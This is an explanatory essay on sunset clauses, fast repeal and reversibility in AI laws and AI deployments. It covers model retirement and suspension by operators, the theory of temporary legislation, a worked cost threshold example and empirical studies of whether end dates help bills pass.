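# Sunset clauses, fast repeal and reversibility in AI rules and AI deployments

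## What it means for a law to expire or an AI system to be rolled back

A sunset clause ends a law, a power or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A statute without one stays in force until a later statute repeals it. Legislatures have put sunset clauses into emergency powers, tax cuts, counter-terrorism measures and the charters of regulatory agencies, and a draft US federal AI law released in 2026 has a three-year sunset clause. Companies that run AI systems can use technical tools to similar effect, by restoring an earlier version of a model, switching off access to it, or retiring it on an announced date.

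The case for using such devices on AI starts from how quickly the technology changes. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) names AI, bioethics and genetics as fields where lawmakers had too little evidence to settle on a lasting rule. Combining an expiry date with a duty of review let them legislate anyway. The paper also argues that sunset clauses have often failed in practice, either because a measure meant to be temporary stayed in force or because nobody examined it seriously before renewing it.

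### Ways to end or undo a law

*The Sunset Process*, from the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, describes how Colorado applies sunset clauses to regulatory agencies. A state office evaluates each agency scheduled to end and reports by October 15 of the year before the agency's end date. To keep the agency, the legislature must pass a bill, which can extend it by at most 15 years. If no bill passes, the agency has one year to wind up its affairs before it closes. It must also refund part of the fee for licences that would have expired after it closed.

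A *conditional sunset* makes expiry depend on an event or evaluation, not only on a date. A state might require safety tests of AI models until a federal agency adopts an equivalent test. Someone then has to decide whether the federal test is equivalent. If the condition is vague, their interpretation can determine whether the law continues or expires, which a fixed date would not allow.

A *review clause* requires someone to re-examine a law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the review finds. For example, an AI statute might require a parliamentary committee to study it after five years. Such clauses are fairly common in Canadian federal and provincial statutes, according to Molloy and colleagues. Review clauses are easily mistaken for sunset clauses, since both set a deadline and may lead to a report, but a law with only a review clause stays in force even if the legislature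 ignores the report. Many laws combine the two, so that the review informs the vote on renewal.

*Expedited repeal* is a procedure for cancelling a rule or an emergency power faster, or with fewer hurdles, than ordinary legislation allows. Under the US Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent federal regulation by a resolution that a Senate minority cannot filibuster, though the president still has to sign it. Here the rule has no end date and lasts until somebody uses the procedure.

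*Preemption* occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. For example, the 2026 federal draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data. The Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes preemption, which replaces state law with federal law, from a moratorium, which pauses the states' authority and need not come with any federal standard, though American debates often conflate the two. Preemption with its own end date falls somewhere between them.

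### How a company withdraws an AI model

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. People who use a hosted model never have the file, which stays on an operator's servers. A user types into an app, or a customer's software sends a request through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), and the servers run the model and send back its output.

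Each request from a customer's software includes a model name, and the operator decides which model file that name points to. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models it is withdrawing, shows that the name gpt-4-turbo-preview pointed to a dated version, gpt-4-0125-preview. If the operator points the name to another version, every program that uses it gets a different model from the next request on, with no change to the customer's code. If the operator stops answering requests to that name, all customers lose the model at once.

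An AI model can have more than one operator, though. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives end dates for the platforms that Anthropic runs, and notes that Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's managed version set their own schedules. A Claude model that has been retired on one platform may still be available on another.

A model has *open weights* if anyone can download, copy and run its trained parameters. The developer can take down the download page but cannot disable the copies already on other people's machines. Those copies are a large part of why some deployments are hard to reverse.

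With that in place, the terms for withdrawing a model are simple enough. A *rollback* replaces a deployed model or update with an earlier version. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025. When it introduced GPT-5 it removed several older models from ChatGPT in one go, and after users complained it restored some of them, as VentureBeat recounts. (A full rollback would have withdrawn GPT-5 as well.)

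*Suspension* switches off access to a model or service but allows it to be restored later. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that were three days old. DW reported that Anthropic temporarily blocked every customer to be sure of complying. The suspension therefore reached far more people than the order did. The government lifted the order on June 30, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic now lists both models as active, so the suspension was also fully reversible.

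*Retirement* is the planned, announced end of access to a model, and *deprecation* is the notice period before it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and retired it on November 30, and requests to that model now return an error. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, though preview versions may get as little as two weeks, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. In June 2026, it told developers that it would shut down the original GPT-5 on December 11.

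A company can retire an AI model without deleting it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but committed to keeping its weights. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

OpenAI uses "sunset" as a synonym for "shut down", which can confuse readers who know the term from law. A legislature sets a sunset date when it passes a law, whereas a company usually picks a retirement date long after the model has gone into use. The dates Anthropic publishes for its active models are minimums. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 will retire "not sooner than" November 9, 2027, which means Anthropic promises to keep the model until then but does not have to withdraw it on that date.

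### The default state

All of these devices change the *default state*, the legal or technical situation that results if nobody acts by the deadline. Gersen (2007) even writes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws "differ only in their respective default rules".

A law that expires unless renewed is much easier to end than one that lasts until repealed. A federal statute has to pass the House and the Senate and then get the president's signature, and so does a repeal. Leaving veto overrides aside, a permanent law therefore survives as long as any one of the three wants to keep it, while any one of them can end a law with a sunset clause by refusing to renew it. Elbridge Gerry argued in the First Congress, during a debate on whether a law on import duties should expire, that the president or a single house could block a repeal. He was answering members who thought an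 end date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law.

Who gains from an expiry date depends on what kind of provision expires. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), contains a restriction, a permission and a preemption.

When a restriction expires, the activity it covered is no longer restricted. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a congressional discussion draft would make AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire a licensed outside auditor. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that these duties would lapse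 after three years unless Congress renewed them. If they lapsed, a developer could release a new model the next day without a federally required framework or audit. Supporters would have to win a second vote in Congress to prevent this, so a developer that disliked the duties could wait for them to end.

When a permission expires, the activity must stop. If a licence to run driverless taxis lasts until the end of a given year, for example, the cars have to come off the road then unless it is renewed. The effect is less strict for a 2015 law, which the draft would extend to 2035, that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. If that protection expired, an AI company could still warn its competitors of an attack, but at its own legal risk. A cautious company would stop, though some might continue. An expiring permission reverses the burden, because the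 companies that want to carry on need the new vote and their opponents don't have to act.

When a preemption expires, states can again enforce the laws it displaced. The draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws that Trahan's office expected it to displace: California's AB 2013, part of a California law on watermarking, and the laws on frontier AI safety in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress did nothing in year three, the states could again enforce any of those laws they had not repealed in the meantime.

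The defaults also interact, so the effect of inaction depends on which provisions expire. Obernolte's summary mentions an end date only for the preemption. According to the two news reports, the federal duties would also end after three years, as would the authorities of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would license the auditors. If so, inaction would bring back roughly the state rules that existed before. If only the federal duties expired and the preemption stayed, inaction would leave the largest developers with no federal or state law aimed at model development. If only the preemption expired, they would be subject to both federal and state rules. The phrase "three-year sunset" could describe any of these arrangements.

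Congress may choose none of these options. In July 2026, House members introduced a stand-alone bill that took its audits and transparency reports from the draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators had a separate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

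AI deployments have default states too. A hosted model with no retirement date goes on answering requests. Once the operator announces a date, the model stops on that day unless the operator changes its mind, and software that depends on the model stops working for any customer who overlooked the email. A downloaded model keeps running for as long as somebody wants to run it. The legal and technical defaults can therefore conflict. If permission to deploy a hosted model lapses, the operator can comply within the hour, but if the model has open weights, thousands of copies may keep running, and enforcement has to reach each person who runs one.

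### A short history of temporary laws

English parliaments were passing temporary laws by 1500, and by the mid-1770s most American colonial legislatures had committees that reported on which temporary laws needed renewal. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit in the *Federalist Papers* with arguments that people still make for sunset clauses. He said legislators would have to debate the matter again in front of their voters, and the opposition would get a regular chance to raise the alarm. Gersen is not sure Hamilton was right, since a temporary law may be easier to pass and may get a less thorough debate when it comes up for renewal.

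The idea of putting whole agencies on a timetable is more recent. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later sat on the Supreme Court, urged President Roosevelt to abolish each agency within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it. Roosevelt was delighted by the suggestion but never acted on it, according to Douglas's account, which McMurtry repeats in *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002). In the 1970s the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public-interest group, popularised the idea under the name "sunset". The political scientist Theodore Lowi said, in remarks that the Ripon Society published, that the group had "innocently" stolen the idea from him and found a better name for it. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) counted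 another 35 states that followed within six years. In 1978 the US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill to review most federal programmes at least every ten years, but it never became law.

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had stopped using the process. McMurtry cites a study that attributed this to the money and time the reviews took, lobbying by vested interests, low public participation and the disappointment of people who had expected more agencies to close. The study also attributed some closures and many smaller reforms to the reviews. In 2002, at least 18 states still had an active sunset law. Most of the early laws applied to agencies, and the Archbridge Institute argues that expiry dates on regulations themselves are a distinct tool that should be assessed separately. Australia has used such dates widely. Under a 2003 act, regulations and similar instruments expire after ten years unless the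 law exempts them or the government defers the date.

Colorado built its system for licensing boards and similar bodies, and a ten-year cycle may suit them. But ten years is longer than ChatGPT has existed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired about 14 months after its release. Which AI rules and deployments, if any, should end or be reversible by design, and what should happen if nobody has acted by the deadline?

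## Theories of when temporary rules beat permanent ones

The main theoretical argument for an end date is that legislators will know more at the second vote than they did at the first. Gersen bases much of his defence of temporary laws on this argument, and says the benefit depends on how uncertain legislators are at the start. A deadline gives them an easy way to correct a law that was probably a mistake, but when they were probably right, renewal requires another round of bargaining and gives opponents an easy chance to defeat a good law. He therefore favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, and uses terrorism after September 2001 as his case study.

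### What a second vote adds

Suppose Congress requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors for three years. Before the requirement expires, legislators can see what the audits cost and whether they found any problems. They could study the same evidence under a permanent law, but that law would stay in force even if they never did.

Evidence from a temporary law may mislead legislators, because people behave differently under a law they expect to end. A company facing a three-year audit requirement might hire consultants instead of building its own safety team. The audits would then look less useful than permanent ones would have been, and Congress might drop a rule it should have kept. Temporary tax breaks, by contrast, look more effective than they are because taxpayers rush to use them before they expire. Gersen concludes that temporary laws work best when new information comes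 from sources the law doesn't affect, such as scientific research that would continue anyway.

He also expects a deadline to limit the damage from panic. People tend to overestimate new and vivid risks, and politicians often can't refuse to respond. A temporary law lets them respond now and make the lasting decision once people have calmed down. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, objects that people can also underreact, because they discount distant losses and tolerate hazards they already live with. This fits the history of lead, asbestos and cigarettes, which lawmakers took decades to regulate. When people underreact, the first law will be too weak, and its expiry would remove even that protection. Gersen grants that public demand for a law can be too low as well as too high. The argument from panic therefore supports a sunset clause only on a law that legislators passed in a panic,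 and it's not obvious that most AI laws fit that description.

Companies usually know more than legislators about their own products. A temporary law gives them some reason to be honest, since a lobbyist who misleads a committee may face the same committee when the law comes up for renewal. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* models this using the US terrorism insurance act of 2002 and finds that a temporary law can induce lobbies to reveal information useful for the renewal. Kysar thinks frequent contact with lobbyists could just as well lead legislators to act for them. Both effects seem plausible for AI, where developers hold most of the information about their models. The threat of being caught only encourages honesty if legislators can independently check what developers tell them.

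Temporary laws are also easier to pass, because opponents have less to lose. Gersen calculates the value of a law that gives some group a benefit of v a year, where each year's benefit counts for a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ), which is 10v when δ = 0.9. A three-year law with no chance of renewal is worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v, or 2.71v. If opponents' losses follow the same pattern, they lose just over a quarter as much from the three-year law. The real gap is smaller, because Congress repeals some permanent laws and renews many temporary ones. In return for accepting a temporary law, the majority gets to force the subject onto a later Congress's agenda, although it can't control what that Congress decides.

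Economists would describe the deadline as an option, meaning a right, but not an obligation, to change course later. Suppose a law has an even chance of being worth +10 or −10 over its later life. A legislature that must keep the law expects 0 on average, while one that learns the law's value and can then end it without loss expects 5, half of 10. The difference is the *option value*. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors fund a start-up in stages so that they can abandon it between stages. He adds that investors can usually set clearer milestones than legislators can.

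Kysar points out that permanent laws can also adapt, because Congress can repeal them. In her example, Congress wrote a travel ban on HIV-positive foreigners into law in 1993 but did not remove it until 2008, 15 years later, after scientists agreed that such travel posed no health risk. A sunset clause adds value to the extent that it makes ending a law easier.

### The objections of Calabresi and Kysar

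Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a judge, shared the worry about outdated laws but thought that expiry dates were a poor remedy. *Calabresian Sunset* (Hutchinson and Morgan, 1982), a review of his book *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*, describes his main complaint as being that age is a bad guide to whether a law is obsolete, so a fixed period ends some laws that people want to keep and leaves others unexamined for far too long. Expiry also doesn't guarantee that the current majority gets its way, because it shifts the advantage of inertia from a law's supporters to its opponents. Calabresi preferred to let courts rework outdated statutes.

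He was criticizing expiry for statutes in general, and Gersen's narrower proposal avoids part of the criticism. An AI rule is more likely than most to be out of date within a few years. But the point about inertia applies to AI laws as much as to any others, and *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* takes it further. In its model, renewal depends on whether the legislators who can block a bill would accept the permanent policy that applies if the temporary one lapses, not on the temporary policy itself. A senator who thinks a federal AI audit rule is mediocre may be happy to let it lapse if the alternative is no rule at all, but may vote to renew it if the alternative is a patchwork of stricter state rules. The quality of the audits is the same in either case, so legislators could renew or drop the rule without having learned anything about whether it works.

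Kysar's criticism comes mainly from tax law. Kysar reports that more than a hundred tax provisions had end dates early in this century, up from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s. Budget rules explain much of the growth, because a tax cut that officially ends in two years looks cheaper than a permanent one, even if everybody expects Congress to renew it. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, likewise argues that Congress used end dates to get around budget limits and enact what were really permanent laws. End dates chosen for this reason are unrelated to when useful evidence will arrive.

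Recurring deadlines also let legislators extract support from interested groups. A legislator who wants an industry's campaign contributions can more credibly threaten to let a law the industry likes expire than to repeal it, because letting it expire is much easier. When an aide asked why Congress didn't make the expiring tax breaks permanent, one member answered, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Lobbyists also benefit, because a client whose tax break keeps expiring has to keep paying for lobbying.

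Gersen answers that an industry will pay less for a shorter law, so the total it pays need not rise. Kysar replies that US law caps what a donor can give at one time, so a legislator can collect more from a series of small deals than from one big one. Neither has strong evidence. Kysar relies largely on anecdotes, and Gersen calls his own reasoning about the losses from lobbying "highly speculative". Kysar's mechanism is more convincing, though, because it explains why both legislators and donors might prefer that the law never become permanent. A three-year preemption of state AI laws would fit her account because it would be valuable to a few rich companies, which would have to seek its renewal every three years.

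Temporary laws also make planning harder. General Electric listed the possible expiry of one tax provision as a risk in its 2007 annual report, although Congress had extended that provision all four previous times. James Madison raised a similar objection in 1790, after Thomas Jefferson wrote to him that every law naturally expires after 19 years because no generation may bind the next. Madison replied that violent struggles over property would break out as each expiry date approached. Renewals take up legislators' time too. Kysar cites a 1992 study by Christine DeGregorio in which expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56% of committee chairs.

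Kysar concludes with a presumption against temporary laws, but she would relax it for emergencies and experiments. This puts her closer to Gersen than she first appears. Both could accept an AI audit rule that Congress wrote as an experiment and set to expire when results were due. If Congress instead chose the expiry date to lower a bill's cost or make it easier to pass, Kysar would object and Gersen would have less reason to defend the choice.

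### A worked example

A rough calculation helps to see how these arguments trade off. Compare a law that has a sunset clause with the same law without one. The clause pays when

p × L × Δ > (1 − p) × B × q + c

The left side is the expected gain. Here p is the chance that the law is bad, L is the loss if a bad law stays, and Δ is how much the clause lowers a bad law's chance of surviving. The right side is the expected cost, where B is the benefit lost if a good law lapses, q is the chance that a good law lapses, and c is the cost of renewal.

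The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Let L and B both be 10. A bad law has a 60% chance of surviving without a sunset clause and a 20% chance with one, so Δ = 0.4. A good law has a 15% chance of lapsing, and c = 0.5. The clause is then worth including when 4p > 1.5(1 − p) + 0.5, which means p above about 0.36. So a sunset clause can make sense even when legislators think a law is probably good, as long as they have serious doubts about it.

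Rearranging the formula gives a threshold of (Bq + c) / (LΔ + Bq), which makes it easy to change one number at a time:

| Change from the base case | Threshold for p |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.36 |
| Renewal costs twice as much (c = 1) | 0.45 |
| Good laws rarely lapse (q = 5%) | 0.22 |
| A bad law does lasting harm after the deadline (L = 30) | 0.15 |
| Half of a bad law's harm is done before the deadline (L = 5) | 0.57 |
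| The lapse of a good law allows irreversible harm (B = 30) | 0.59 |
| Slow learning (survival falls only from 60% to 50%) | 0.80 |
| Very slow learning (survival falls only from 60% to 55%) | 1.00 |

Irreversible harm can raise or lower the threshold for choosing a temporary rule. An end date is very valuable if a bad rule would permanently drive more small AI developers out of business each year, but it comes too late to help much if most of them would close in the first year. If a good rule lapses, irreversible harm may also occur before it is renewed. For example, if a law against releasing the open weights of dangerous models lapses for a month and a developer releases some in that time, Congress can't recall the copies by renewing the law.

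Slow learning always weakens the case for a sunset clause. Legislators who can't tell at the deadline whether a law is working are not much more likely to end a bad law than they were before. If the chance that a bad law survives falls by only five percentage points, the threshold reaches 1 and the clause is never worthwhile. Thresholds above 0.5 are hard to meet in practice because, when L and B are equal, a legislature that thinks a law is more likely bad than good will usually not pass it, except perhaps as an experiment.

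The calculation also covers only one deadline. A good law with a 15% chance of lapsing at each of three renewals has a 39% chance of lapsing by the third, which is a reason to be wary of very short sunset periods.

### Why the deadline may come too late

Congress may be unable to undo a choice by the time it knows better, contrary to what has been assumed so far. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980. While a technology is new, society could easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as *Collingridge's dilemma*.

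*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes much the same problem for AI. It adds that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. It compares this to a pandemic, where closing borders does the most good before anyone knows much about the disease.

The dilemma makes it hard to choose a sunset date. Suppose that a one-year deadline would lower a bad law's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, because little evidence would exist yet. A three-year deadline would lower it by 40 points, and a ten-year deadline by only 10, because everyone would have adapted to the law by then. In the example above, the thresholds would be 0.80, 0.36 and 0.80. Legislators would have to guess the middle date in advance, and Kysar doubts that they can.

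Collingridge's argument supports end dates on permissions much more than on restrictions. If a restriction on some use of AI lapses and companies then deploy that use widely, Congress may find it very hard to bring the restriction back, which would make the lapse close to permanent. When a permission expires, Congress can at least decide whether to renew it before the use spreads further.

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave one reason early choices become hard to reverse. In his 1989 model, each person who adopts a technology makes it more useful to the next, which economists call *increasing returns*. Suppose half of buyers value system A at 10 and system B at 7, and the other half value them the other way around. Buyers arrive in random order, and each existing user adds 1 to a system's value. Once either system is more than three users ahead, every later buyer will choose it, even those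 who would otherwise prefer the other, so the order in which early buyers arrive determines which system wins.

A sunset clause doesn't reverse that kind of lead. If a temporary federal rule required one format for labelling AI-generated images, companies would probably keep using the format after the rule expired, because everyone else's software could read it.

Laws can also create their own supporters, because people who get money, jobs or rights from a law organise to keep it. The political scientist Paul Pierson developed this idea, known as *policy feedback*, in the 1990s. Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, licensed auditors would earn their living from a federal audit requirement. They would have a strong reason to defend it when it came up for renewal, whether or not the audits had prevented any harm. Feedback may also create opponents, because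 the audited companies would know exactly what they had paid, but nobody would know which accidents the audits had prevented.

Kysar's example of Social Security, the US public pension system, shows why an end date may not solve this. People rely on the pensions, and she argues that this reliance constrains later Congresses more than the lack of a sunset clause does. With a ten-year end date, workers would have had reason not to count on the system, and it could not have worked as a pension unless they did. The same may be true of any AI rule that needs large investments up front, such as a national testing laboratory. People may not invest enough for the rule to work if they believe the deadline, but if they don't believe it, they will invest and then lobby for renewal.

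### Dates and events

Calabresi's complaint about age suggests tying expiry to an event instead of a date. Aviation already has a version of this for software tools. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the requalification rules in DO-330, a standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft software. A company can reuse a qualified tool without a new examination if the tool, its requirements and the setting all stay the same. If only the setting changes, the qualification lapses unless the company shows that the new setting is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the company has to requalify it, although an analysis of the change can limit how much it has to redo. A change matters if it affects the link between the tool's output and the certification objectives, however small the change looks.

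A purely date-based rule would work worse for AI models than an event trigger. If regulators approved each model for three years, they would have to re-examine a model even if nobody had changed it. An operator could also point the same model name at a new version the day after approval and wait three years for the next check. An event trigger would require a check as soon as the version changed. US medical regulators do something similar, according to Zietsman. The maker of an AI medical device can define in advance which changes it may make and what performance would require it to go back to the regulator.

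Zietsman wants the written policies and instructions that govern AI systems to include event triggers, a maximum interval between reviews, and the name of whoever is responsible for starting one. He is promoting his own framework, so his enthusiasm for the aviation model warrants some skepticism. He acknowledges that aviation's methods assume software that gives the same output for the same input, which AI models often don't. That makes it much harder to show that a new setting is "equivalent".

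A law can also be written to adjust automatically, without a vote. In *Dynamic Legislation*, Kysar (2019) prefers this to sunset dates because it avoids repeated expiry deadlines and gives lobbyists fewer opportunities. US tax brackets already move with inflation, and some unemployment benefits depend on a state's unemployment rate. But such laws take a lot of effort to design, and they work best where a good numerical index exists.

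AI doesn't have an index as dependable as the inflation rate. Kolt and colleagues note that progress has already made several AI benchmarks obsolete, and that OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, solved over 25% of the problems in a hard mathematics test on which earlier models had solved 2%. A rule that took effect at 20% would have gone from irrelevant to binding with a single release. Legislators might have wanted that, but companies would have had no time to prepare.

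Event triggers depend on drafters thinking of the right event and on somebody reporting that it has happened. Kolt and colleagues observe that the EU can add AI uses to the high-risk list in its AI Act, but that it's unclear what information would lead it to do so. They don't think this is necessarily a flaw, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. A fixed date doesn't depend on anyone predicting or reporting an event. Requiring a review at the event or after a fixed period, whichever comes first, covers some of the weaknesses of each approach.

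The aviation rule also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. This makes sense for a permission, because a developer that wants to keep a model in use has the test results and can be asked to produce them. For a restriction, the same logic would require the regulator to prove that the danger still existed, often with evidence that only the developer held.

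## Statistical studies and an experiment on sunset clauses

Gersen calculated that opponents lose less from a temporary law than from a permanent one. If so, bills with a sunset clause should pass more often, and researchers have tested this on bills in the US Congress and in randomised surveys. Others have counted how many temporary laws and agencies ended, and two researchers have tried to measure whether sunset laws made American states richer. There are few such studies, and those reporting the largest numbers are the least credible.

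### Whether an end date helps a bill to pass

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. About 31% of them had a time limit. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that 13% of the time-limited bills became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. That is roughly 41 temporary laws and 35 permanent ones, so the comparison is based on fewer than 80 enacted bills.

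The gap doesn't prove that end dates help bills pass, because sponsors decide which bills get one. A sponsor who expects strong opposition may add an end date to win votes, which would make end dates look less helpful than they are. But Congress also writes many spending bills for a fixed period and can hardly avoid passing some of them, which would make end dates look more helpful.

Fagan and Bilgel tried to avoid this problem with an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a sponsor includes an end date but does not otherwise affect whether the bill passes. They used the sponsor's number of children. If legislators with more children use sunset clauses at a different rate, and their bills also pass at a different rate, they attribute the difference in passage to the clauses. They estimate that a sunset clause has an average effect on passage of 60%, or about 20% when the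 bill already has one.

The study's main weakness is its instrument, family size, which varies with age, religion and party. Any of those could affect what a legislator proposes and how much help the bill gets. The size of the effect is also unclear. Underhill and Ayres say a sunset clause raises the probability of passage by about 60%, which would turn a 5% chance into 8%. An increase of 60 percentage points would not be credible, because it would mean that most of the permanent bills that failed would have passed with an end date. The smaller effect is plausible, but we can't tell from passage rates whose minds the clause changed.

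In an experiment in autumn 2019, Underhill and Ayres paid 1,639 US adults $3 each to read about one imaginary bill in Congress and answer questions about it. They assigned each person a bill at random, so a sunset clause could not be a sign of anything else about the bill.

Half the bills aimed to reduce deaths from drug overdoses, and each participant given this topic read one of three versions. The liberal version let people use drugs legally in places with medical help, the neutral one trained police and paramedics to respond to overdoses, and the conservative one raised the penalties for possession. The other half aimed to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. The liberal version covered more people, including some undocumented migrants, the neutral one gave recipients more information, and the conservative one required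 many of them to work or volunteer.

A third of participants read nothing about an end date. Another third learned that the law would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest read about a conditional sunset, under which the law would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Two topics, three political slants and three sunset conditions made 18 groups of about 91 people. Participants then rated their support for the law on a seven-point scale. The table shows the averages, with the two topics combined:

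| Readers and type of law | No sunset clause | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, liberal law | 4.75 | 4.49 | 4.68 |
| Everyone, neutral law | 5.64 | 5.56 | 5.50 |
| Everyone, conservative law | 3.54 | 3.87 | 3.92 |
| Liberals, liberal law | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Liberals, conservative law | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal law | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
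| Conservatives, conservative law | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Across all the bills, a sunset clause made no detectable difference to support. The estimated effect was −0.003 points for a standard sunset and +0.056 for a conditional one, each with a standard error of 0.112. An average effect of more than about a quarter of a point is therefore unlikely.

Conservative laws were the exception, because both kinds of sunset clause raised support for them. The increase was statistically significant among liberals, at 0.55 points for a standard sunset and 0.63 for a conditional one. Sunset clauses did not raise conservatives' support for liberal laws in the same way. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side compromises and the other does not, and they warn that widespread use of sunset clauses could slowly push legislation to the right. Even with a sunset clause, liberals' average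 support for the conservative law was below the midpoint of 4, meaning that they still opposed it on average.

The table also suggests that a trial period may simply have made tougher drug penalties and work requirements look more reasonable to people of all views, in which case nobody was fooled. If a sunset clause worked as a concession, conservatives should have liked conservative laws less with one. Instead, their support rose by 0.40 and 0.60 points, almost as much as liberals' did. Those rises are less certain, because each group had only 51 to 71 conservatives, and the larger rise was significant in one regression but only marginally significant in another.

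The results also call for caution because Underhill and Ayres had enough participants to test the whole sample but not the subgroups, and they did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They had expected liberals and conservatives to respond equally, so they developed their explanations for the difference after seeing the results. They also point out that both of their topics had fairly liberal goals. A bill on border security might have produced a different pattern.

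A secondary result may help to explain the main one. When a bill had a sunset clause, conservatives were more inclined than liberals to think Congress would keep the law even if it failed (3.60 against 2.93 on the seven-point scale), and people who expect that have little reason to see an end date as a concession. Participants also showed no clear preference for conditional sunsets over standard ones, which gives little support to the hope that promising an evaluation will win over sceptics.

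### What citizens can tell us about legislators

A survey like this can show whether people like a law better when they learn it will expire, but it can't reproduce the bargaining in a legislature, where members trade votes, answer to party leaders and may have watched Congress extend the same tax break several times. Underhill and Ayres's participants came from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and 77% had a four-year degree. Underhill and Ayres reply that legislators have much the same cognitive biases as other people, at least in their early years in office, and that citizens sometimes vote on laws directly in ballot measures.

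Average support may also be the wrong measure. A clause that wins over three senators out of a hundred can decide whether a bill passes, yet a change that small would not be visible in a survey average. Legislators also use sunset clauses for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as making a tax cut look cheaper under budget rules. So Underhill and Ayres's null result doesn't necessarily conflict with Fagan and Bilgel's positive one.

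Experiments in Israel suggest that how legislators present the choice matters. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked Jewish Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical means when interrogating national security suspects. When the policy was new and each person saw only one version, 60.2% approved a temporary policy and 55.0% a permanent one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

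In another of their experiments, 192 people said whether they approved of the policy with no time limit, and then whether they would approve it for six months. About 11% of those who had said no switched to yes. They were only about 5% of the whole group, so the result falls short of the 11% shift in votes that Motsenok and colleagues note could decide the fate of a controversial policy. The six-month version was also less popular overall (43.2% against 52.6%), because many people who had approved the open-ended policy turned down the short one. Some of them may have wanted it to be permanent.

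A further 395 people could choose rejection, one of three temporary periods or permanent approval. Of these, 43.8% chose one of the temporary periods, 38.7% chose rejection and 17.5% chose permanent approval. Motsenok and colleagues conclude that temporary options raise approval when people can compare them with the alternatives. That goes further than the design allows, since everybody in this experiment saw the temporary options. Those options may have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen rejection, or only people who would otherwise have chosen permanent approval.

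The menu did have one clear effect. When the shortest period offered was six months, 12.6% of people chose one year, but when the shortest was one year, 32.5% chose it. People seem to have picked the most cautious approval available without much regard to its length. If legislators behave similarly, whoever drafts the options for an AI bill has much influence over its end date, and that date may have little to do with how long it takes to learn whether the rule works.

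Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, a law professor who studies temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, told Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, that he and his colleagues had found members openly saying they would oppose a law if it were permanent but support it as a temporary one. These statements are direct evidence that some legislators think this way, but they don't show how often this happens.

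### How often temporary laws end

Many people believe that legislatures always renew temporary laws, and part of the Israeli survey gives a reason to expect this. Motsenok and colleagues told some participants that the interrogation policy was already in force and about to expire. Of these, 74.8% approved it, compared with 59.2% of those who thought it was new. Approval differed little between participants told that the policy had existed for six months and those told five years. Participants had no information about whether the policy had worked, though some may have assumed it had because officials wanted to extend it.

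Evidence from Israel's Knesset supports the opposite conclusion. In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) studied the Knesset's use of temporary laws since the country's first years and found that, contrary to the common assumption, most of those in the study had expired. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all new laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015.

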